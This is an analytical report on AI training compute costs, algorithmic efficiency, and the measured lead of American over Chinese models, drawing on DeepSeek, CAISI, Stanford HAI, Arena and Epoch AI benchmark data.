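The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the hours that DeepSeek's H800 chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a large body of text (pre-training) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Learning to answer well (post-training) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
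| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek pointed out that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, and it also excludes salaries. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's final run used about 4 per cent of those chips.

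Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, and for another 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price.

DeepSeek's own test results, in per cent, show where the models were strong:

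| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE Verified) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 16.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| Recalling facts (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

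R1 equalled o1 in mathematics but did far worse on factual questions. On 24 January 2025 it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers.

### Estimating V3's training compute

Training the letter-sorting model at the start of this report took six FLOP per weight for each letter. The same rule applies to each token, a word or piece of a word, that a language model learns from. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

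6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone can count the model's weights, because DeepSeek published them. The number of tokens is harder to verify, as Amodei notes, but it can be checked against the reported chip-hours. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2,664,000 chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 17 per cent of an H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers, which is plausible for a large run in which chips often wait for data. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many hours, its chips would have had to run faster than their maximum speed. The token count and the chip-hours are therefore consistent, though both come from DeepSeek.

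Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on the reasoning stage.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 uses so few of its weights at a time because it is a mixture of experts, which means many of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, plus some experts that process every token. Using all 671 billion weights on every token would take 18 times as much compute.

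That does not make V3 18 times as efficient, because the fair comparison is with a conventional model of the same quality, and one with 671 billion weights would probably be better than V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate, taken from earlier studies, that mixtures of experts save about half the compute.

A mixture of experts wastes chips if most tokens go to the same few experts. Developers usually discourage this by penalising uneven use during training, but a large penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score, which it lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when the expert was underused.

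DeepSeek also reduced the chip time needed for each operation. It did much of the arithmetic with fast 8-bit numbers, which also take up less memory, and scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while they exchanged results. The scheduling was especially useful because Nvidia had given the H800 slower connections than the H100 to comply with American export rules. Multi-head latent attention, another technique DeepSeek used, compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory during inference.

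The $5.6 million reflects two kinds of savings. The mixture of experts reduced the number of operations DeepSeek needed to reach a given quality, which is algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense. The 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling reduced the chip-hours needed for each operation, which lowered the cost without changing the FLOP count.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A developer's effective compute is *A* × *C*, where *A* is its algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method and *C* is its training compute in FLOP.

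Analysts can use effective compute to turn a compute ratio into a lag. Suppose the leader has effective compute *E*, the follower has *E*/*R*, and both grow by a factor *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *T* years, when:

(*E*/*R*) × *g*ᵀ = *E*

Cancelling *E* gives *g*ᵀ = *R*, and taking logarithms gives:

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If the leader has ten times as much effective compute and *g* is 10, the lag is one year. If the follower uses its compute twice as efficiently as the leader, *R* falls from 10 to 5 and the lag falls to ln 5 / ln 10 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. Removing the lag would take a tenfold efficiency advantage.

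The growth factor *g* is the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 study that put efficiency growth at twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a best guess of tenfold. With fivefold growth in compute, these rates give the following lags for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

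| Yearly efficiency growth | *g* | Lag with equal efficiency | Lag if the follower is twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| 6 | 30 | 8.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 | 50 | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

Faster progress shortens the follower's lag even when it helps both developers equally. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, but it needs less time to reach the leader's current level.

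The Institute for Progress estimates that sixteen times as much training compute should put the United States 13 months ahead, which corresponds to a *g* of about 13 in the formula. The lead it observes is half as long, 6.5 months, which implies an effective compute ratio of 4, the square root of 16. Chinese developers would then have to be getting about four times as much out of each unit of compute, through better methods or by learning from American models.

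R1 fits the formula less well. With a tenth of o1's compute, it should have been 7 to 12 months behind, but it came out only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Amodei's explanation is that training models to reason was new, so any company with a strong base model could make large gains with little compute and briefly catch up. Measured from GPT-4o's release, R1 was about eight months behind. Epoch assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

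The formula assumes that both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's grows tenfold a year and the follower's fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is at the level the leader reached 12 months ago (the backward-looking gap), but will need 17 months to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking gap). In that case, the forward-looking gap better measures how much the compute shortage delays the follower.

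### How analysts estimate algorithmic progress

To estimate algorithmic progress, analysts look for improvements that extra compute does not explain. They can pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute in each period, and measure how fast that amount of compute falls. This method is simple, but a few unusual models can distort the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 244 million times in a year.

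Analysts can also fit an equation that predicts many models' performance from their compute and release date, and take the effect of the date as the estimate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, and many later forecasts used this figure. The method treats all developers as equally efficient at any one date, which is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

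More recent estimates use different tests and methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale by giving each model a capability and each test a difficulty, then choosing the values that best predicted the scores. Their main method found a sixfold efficiency gain a year, but two other methods found tenfold and twentyfold gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts. It estimated how much of the growth in task length came from compute and attributed the rest to efficiency, but its estimate of compute's effect came from only two families of models.

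*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular developers. It reports a shared gain of 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports experiments rather than a survey of released models. The experiments trained small models using the published methods and text collections of different years.

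| Source | What it measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 tests combined | 6 (range 2–50) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues | One test of knowledge and reasoning | about 3.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Ten easy tests on small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
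| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 (range 2–50) |

The ranges are wide, and agreement between estimates may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some well-known estimates of about three- or fourfold a year describe the cost of training a model, while another describes the cost of running one.

"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. In the small-scale experiments, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest model in these experiments used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 330,000 times less than V3. Small models may benefit more from carefully filtered text, while many design improvements help only in large models or make it possible to train them.

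### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They tested many of these innovations on a small model, where together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an older design.

They then trained models of several sizes using the LSTM, a design common before 2017, and the transformer, which has largely replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed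 a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

The largest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated the trend a long way, by about five orders of magnitude in compute. But if they are right about its direction, small developers have gained much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

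The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. A mixture of experts needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any scale, so its advantage does not grow as developers train larger models. Compared with LSTMs, however, the same series of models appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year.

This is a problem for the lag formula, which treats efficiency as the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the opposite extreme with a model in which effective compute equals min(*A*, *C*) × *C*. Better algorithms then help only developers with enough compute to use them. If *A* is 100, a follower with 10 units of compute has an effective compute of 100 and a leader with 100 units has 10,000, so a tenfold advantage in compute becomes a hundredfold advantage in effective compute.

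In this extreme case, the follower cannot match the leader's model until it has as much physical compute as the leader used. With compute growing fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 17 months behind, however good the available algorithms become. Real progress probably falls between the two extremes, so the 12-month figure may be too short for a follower whose main disadvantage is a lack of compute.

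### Whether one developer can stay more efficient

Mertens and colleagues looked for lasting differences between developers in data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation predicts a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. If a developer's models consistently score higher than their compute and release period would predict, the researchers attribute the difference to the developer.

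The study found that developers differed in how efficiently they used compute, but DeepSeek did not stand out. Its models were 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, while Microsoft's were 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft is known for small models trained on carefully prepared and synthetic data, so this result is weak evidence of who could build the best large model. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A single impressive model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has a lasting advantage.

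For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 77 per cent of performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. These shares come from one test, and the data end just after R1's release, so they may not fully reflect later gains from training models to reason. They still suggest that secret methods matter more for making a small model good than for making the best model.

A developer could hold an advantage for longer by keeping its methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that secrecy would slow smaller developers down, but that they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress reached the whole field. DeepSeek gave up much of this protection by publishing its methods.

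### Why efficiency also helps the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can get better performance from the same budget.

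Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training, a follower spends $10 million, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient for both. The follower can now build the model that previously cost $100 million, but the leader can build one that would have cost $1 billion, so it is still ahead.

The follower can catch up if useful performance has a limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain. Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to extend their advantage by spending more and keeping discoveries secret. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

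Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 was in line with an existing trend of falling costs. He guessed that the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier. A model on trend would therefore cost about an eighth as much as those models. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost a little less than a fifth as much, which is slightly worse than the trend.

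That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. If efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a model on trend would cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet, and V3 would be better than expected. If it improves tenfold a year, as Epoch guesses, a model on trend would cost a twentieth as much, and V3 would be far worse than expected. Amodei's comparison shows convincingly that V3 was not hundreds of times cheaper than its rivals, but it cannot show whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend.

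Epoch AI argues that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. To close the gap, a smaller developer needs methods that help it much more than they help its larger rivals. Testing new ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas work better at large scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google developed the transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, and both companies had plenty of compute.

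Smaller and larger developers can copy each other's discoveries. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch thinks distillation helps followers more than leaders and could reduce the compute they need by a factor of several, though probably not ten. If distillation made a follower three times as efficient, its 12-month lag would shrink to 6.3 months with a *g* of 10.

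The opposing argument is that scarcity forces developers to innovate. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* treats DeepSeek's success as evidence against relying on the controls. Epoch sees some merit in the idea because a developer short of compute has more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it. A company with enormous training runs loses more when an experiment fails, so it may prefer methods it already trusts.

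DeepSeek's work on communication between chips supports this argument, because the H800's slow connections made that communication a bigger problem. Amodei replies that DeepSeek had far too many chips for scarcity to be the main cause of its innovations. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to Congress, found some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed, but rejected the claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. He traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, which already had experience getting the most out of its computers. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to find these savings first, but American companies with many more chips can use them too.

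## Two verdicts on Chinese models in spring 2026

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency compare a model's compute with its performance, so they are only as accurate as the measure of performance. In spring 2026 two prominent assessments of Chinese models seemed to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published on 13 April (MeriTalk, 2026), concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the new DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

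Stanford compared the highest-rated models of March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, while CAISI tested V4 Pro in April and compared it with models including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. But CAISI also found V4 Pro well behind Opus 4.6, although it was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. Much of the disagreement arises because Stanford measured which answers people prefer, while CAISI measured which tasks a model can solve.

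### What a lead of 2.7 per cent means

Stanford took its figure from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers to their questions. Arena turns thousands of these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of Dola-Seed's rating.

The usual chess formula converts a lead of *d* points into the share of contests that the leader should win:

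share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Opus 4.6 leads Dola-Seed by 39 points, so it should win about 56 of every 100 votes between them if there are no ties (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556).

The figure of 2.7 per cent has no such meaning. Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so Arena could add any number to every rating without changing a single prediction:

| Change to every rating | Leader | Follower | Lead as a percentage | Leader's share of votes |
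|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem. A 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, because 0°C is just where water freezes.

Stanford also observed that the gap had stayed in single digits for a year, but a single-digit percentage can be a large difference. With the follower at 1,464, a lead of 146 points is below 10 per cent, yet the leader wins 70 per cent of the votes. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, or 15.2 per cent on Stanford's measure, and should have won 73 per cent of the votes.

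America's lead of 39 points in March 2026, equivalent to 56 votes to 44, was small, and much smaller than its lead in 2023. But it had grown since February 2025, when the best American model led DeepSeek's R1 by only five points, enough for 50.7 per cent of the votes. It was also larger than the 22 points separating the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek's best model in March 2026 trailed Opus 4.6 by 79 points.

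A large difference in ability may also barely show in the votes if most questions are easy. Suppose visitors ask 100 questions. Both models answer 80 of them well, and the votes on those split evenly. The stronger model wins 80 per cent of the votes on the 20 hard questions. It gets 40 votes from the easy questions and 16 from the hard ones, and the total of 56 matches Opus 4.6's lead. On the hard questions alone, the stronger model's lead would be about 240 points.

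Stanford HAI acknowledges that voters may prefer an answer for its length, style or position on the page, and it recommends using Arena alongside other tests. Yet in the chapter's opening summary, it relies on Arena ratings to claim that the gap has closed.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI gave V4 Pro nine tests in five areas. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved, in per cent:

| Test | Area | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
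|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
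| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

Two of the tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use unpublished tasks. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI also assembled the cybersecurity test from 285 hard challenges on a training platform developed at Arizona State University. It estimated V4 Pro's score on that test from only some of the tasks.

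CAISI took several precautions against an unfair result. It chose its tests before seeing the scores. It ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly. For tasks that take many steps, all models used the same software and had the same limits on how much text they could process.

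According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own report presents V4 Pro as about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the last six tests in CAISI's table, V4 Pro averages 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87, but on the first three the averages are 41 and 56. A developer that reported only tests like the last six could therefore show a tie without misstating any score.

Most of those six tests are also too easy to separate strong models. All four models scored at least 90 per cent on all three mathematics tests, so even a much better model could gain only a few points. FrontierScience is an exception, because no model scored above 79 per cent. V4 Pro still did slightly better on it than Opus 4.6. V4 Pro was therefore weaker on some tests than on others, which the single figure of eight months does not show.

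### Item response theory

To combine the tests, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability *θ* and each question has a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Nobody knows either value in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

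The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Take three imaginary models and two tests, and assume that all the questions within a test are equally hard:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not taken | 88% |

If A's ability is set to 0, the easy test's difficulty is also 0, because A answers half of it correctly. A score of 88 per cent requires an ability two units above the difficulty, so B's ability is 2. B answers half of the hard test correctly, so that test's difficulty is 2 and C's ability must be 4. The formula predicts that C would score 98 per cent on the easy test and A 12 per cent on the hard one.

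The choice of 0 for A was arbitrary, as it is for Arena. The two formulas have the same shape, except that this one compares a model with a question instead of with another model. CAISI reports its results in chess-style points, where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

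CAISI's 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is much larger than Arena's 39-point gap, but the two scales measure different things. CAISI's points predict whether a model completes a task, while Arena's predict which answer voters prefer, even when both answers are correct.

CAISI then plotted scores against release dates, using 35 models and 16 tests in all, and fitted a straight line to each country's best models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so the eight-month gap measures how long ago a comparable US model was released. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 points, which covers the statistical uncertainty in the fit. A different choice of tests could easily move the score further.

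### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method to compare models over several years, during which most individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 tests. It works with each model's overall score on a test instead of its answers to individual questions. The expected score of a model with capability *C* is:

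score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*D* is the difficulty of the test and *α* is its slope. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the test separates similar models well but becomes useless sooner. Both values come from the results, so no analyst has to decide how much credit a hard test deserves.

In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a school mathematics competition, and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. Averaging scores would penalise a model that had taken only the harder test. The index instead gives this version a single capability score, 142, and accounts for the gap between its results by the difficulty of the tests.

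Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A rise from 100 to 110 should represent as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150, but it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15 per cent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the same reason as with Arena. A model needs results from at least four tests to get a score. Its score can later change slightly even if nobody tests it again, because new results for other models alter the estimated difficulty of the tests.

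Epoch AI revised the index on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. Because this produces a range of likely capabilities for each AI model, analysts can estimate how likely one is to be better than another, which is more useful than comparing two imprecise scores a point apart.

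Two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the index's formula never quite reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score would require infinite capability. Analysts avoid this by replacing perfect scores with slightly lower ones, but the result depends on the value they choose. Treating a perfect score as 99 per cent puts the model 4.6 units above the difficulty of a test with a slope of 1, while 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. Other tests limit the effect on the final index, but the strongest models, whose order people argue about, are the most likely to get perfect scores.

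### Indices with weights chosen by hand

Many indices use no statistical model and give each test a fixed share of the total. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use other software, gives 40 per cent of the score to tasks that a model carries out as an agent, 30 per cent to conversations with several steps, and the remaining 30 per cent to other categories. Readers can see exactly how much each category counts, but the designers could reasonably have chosen other shares and got a different ranking.

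The revisions that cut Claude Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis's index from 66 to 53 also erased its lead over GPT-6 Astra. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, puts the initial lead at five points. Artificial Analysis then removed GPQA Diamond, on which models had reached the ceiling, and added new measures. These changes cut the lead to two points, and the next revision, three days later, left the models tied.

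CAISI's method combines both approaches. It uses statistics to determine how hard each question is, but CAISI chose to weight all five areas equally and to divide each area's weight equally among its tests. Of the nine tests V4 Pro took, only one covered cybersecurity and one covered abstract reasoning, so each of these counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. As a result, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight, although they are only a third of the tests.

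Simple averages show roughly how much the weighting matters. With CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5 averages 83 per cent and V4 Pro averages 63. If every test counts equally, the averages are 87 and 72, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. That is still larger than a reader would guess from Arena. Weighting every test equally is no more neutral, since mathematics would count three times as much as cybersecurity just because it has three tests.

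Estimating the weights from the data does not remove human judgement either, because someone still has to choose the tests. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field.

### CAISI's stake and the cost comparison

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on chips, so it isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covered earlier models, warned of national security risks. Critics can also cite Arena, which is independent of the government and has shown a narrow gap since early 2025.

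CAISI also describes a fairly steady American lead, of roughly eight months, so the steadiness of Arena's gap is not evidence against it. The two disagree about the size of the lead. Estimates from outside the government are closer to CAISI's than to parity. The Institute for Progress found a lead of 6.5 months, and 80,000 Hours put it at about six. It is also unclear which result would suit the department, because a long lead suggests that the export controls work, while a short one could justify tightening them.

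CAISI's cost comparison favours DeepSeek, which makes simple bias less likely. The earlier evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance. This time CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much worse than V4 Pro on public tests nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI compared the two models' costs on tasks both had solved, in seven of the nine tests. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

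The range is wide partly because the two developers set their prices differently:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has recently processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro is expensive for reading a long new document but cheap for tasks that reuse the same material many times. A job with 100,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output would cost about 19 cents with V4 Pro and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The bill also depends on how many tokens each model needs. These customer prices do not show what either company spends to run its model or whether either is selling at a loss.

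### Tuning models to known tests

Developers know which public tests their customers and rivals will look at, and they can train a model on tasks that closely resemble those tests. Training data may also contain the test questions themselves, which researchers call contamination. Both raise scores more than they raise general ability. Epoch AI finds some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to tests more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones. To limit the problem, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

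Developers can tune a model to Arena too, even though visitors write new questions every day. In a 2025 study that Stanford HAI discusses, Singh and colleagues found that extra data from Arena-style conversations improved performance on tests derived from Arena. They also argued that companies able to try several versions of a model privately gain an advantage over those that cannot. Critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed.

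CAISI's scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to public tests, though the model's better results on DeepSeek's own choice of tests might suggest it. The clearest comparison is between two software tests, the public SWE-Bench Verified and the unpublished PortBench. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the first and 44 on the second, Opus 4.6 scored 79 and 60, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 and 41. GPT-5.4 mini's drop was slightly larger than V4 Pro's, so either OpenAI also tuned its small model to public tests or PortBench is simply hard for models of this strength. V4 Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity test, whose challenges come from an existing training platform.

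Unpublished tests are still much harder to tune a model for, and evaluators are relying on them more. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 per cent to 45 per cent over the two revisions that brought Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra level. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or judge whether they favour one model. When CAISI released V4 Pro's PortBench score, it had not yet published a detailed description of the test.

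Analysts can also give models real work that wasn't designed as a test. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trial covers one research organisation, whose work may be unusually demanding, and the models may have missed the standard by very different amounts. It is better evidence about whether a leading model can replace Epoch's staff than about which country is ahead.

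## Kimi K3 and the lead measured in months

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. Within days, commentators disagreed sharply about how far behind it was. In *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, Alberto wrote that experts used to put China six to nine months behind, and that the lag was now "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days". In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six.

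### K3's results

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three had come out in the previous seven weeks, so these results alone would put K3 roughly level with the best American models.

The win over GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence. If two equally good models took 35 unrelated tests, each would have a better than one-in-three chance of winning at least 19. Moonshot also chose the tests, of which 12 covered images, 12 work as an agent, eight coding, and three knowledge and reasoning. None covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. According to thezvi, Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort throughout, and K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

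K3's best independent result came from WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that two models built from the same request. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3 ranked first, while its predecessor ranked 18th, and that it led in six of seven categories. People preferred its pages about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If all three faced opponents of similar strength, the chess rating formula implies that K3 would beat Fable 5 in about 70 per cent of direct comparisons, which is a large lead but only in making web pages that people like.

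K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In early results it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

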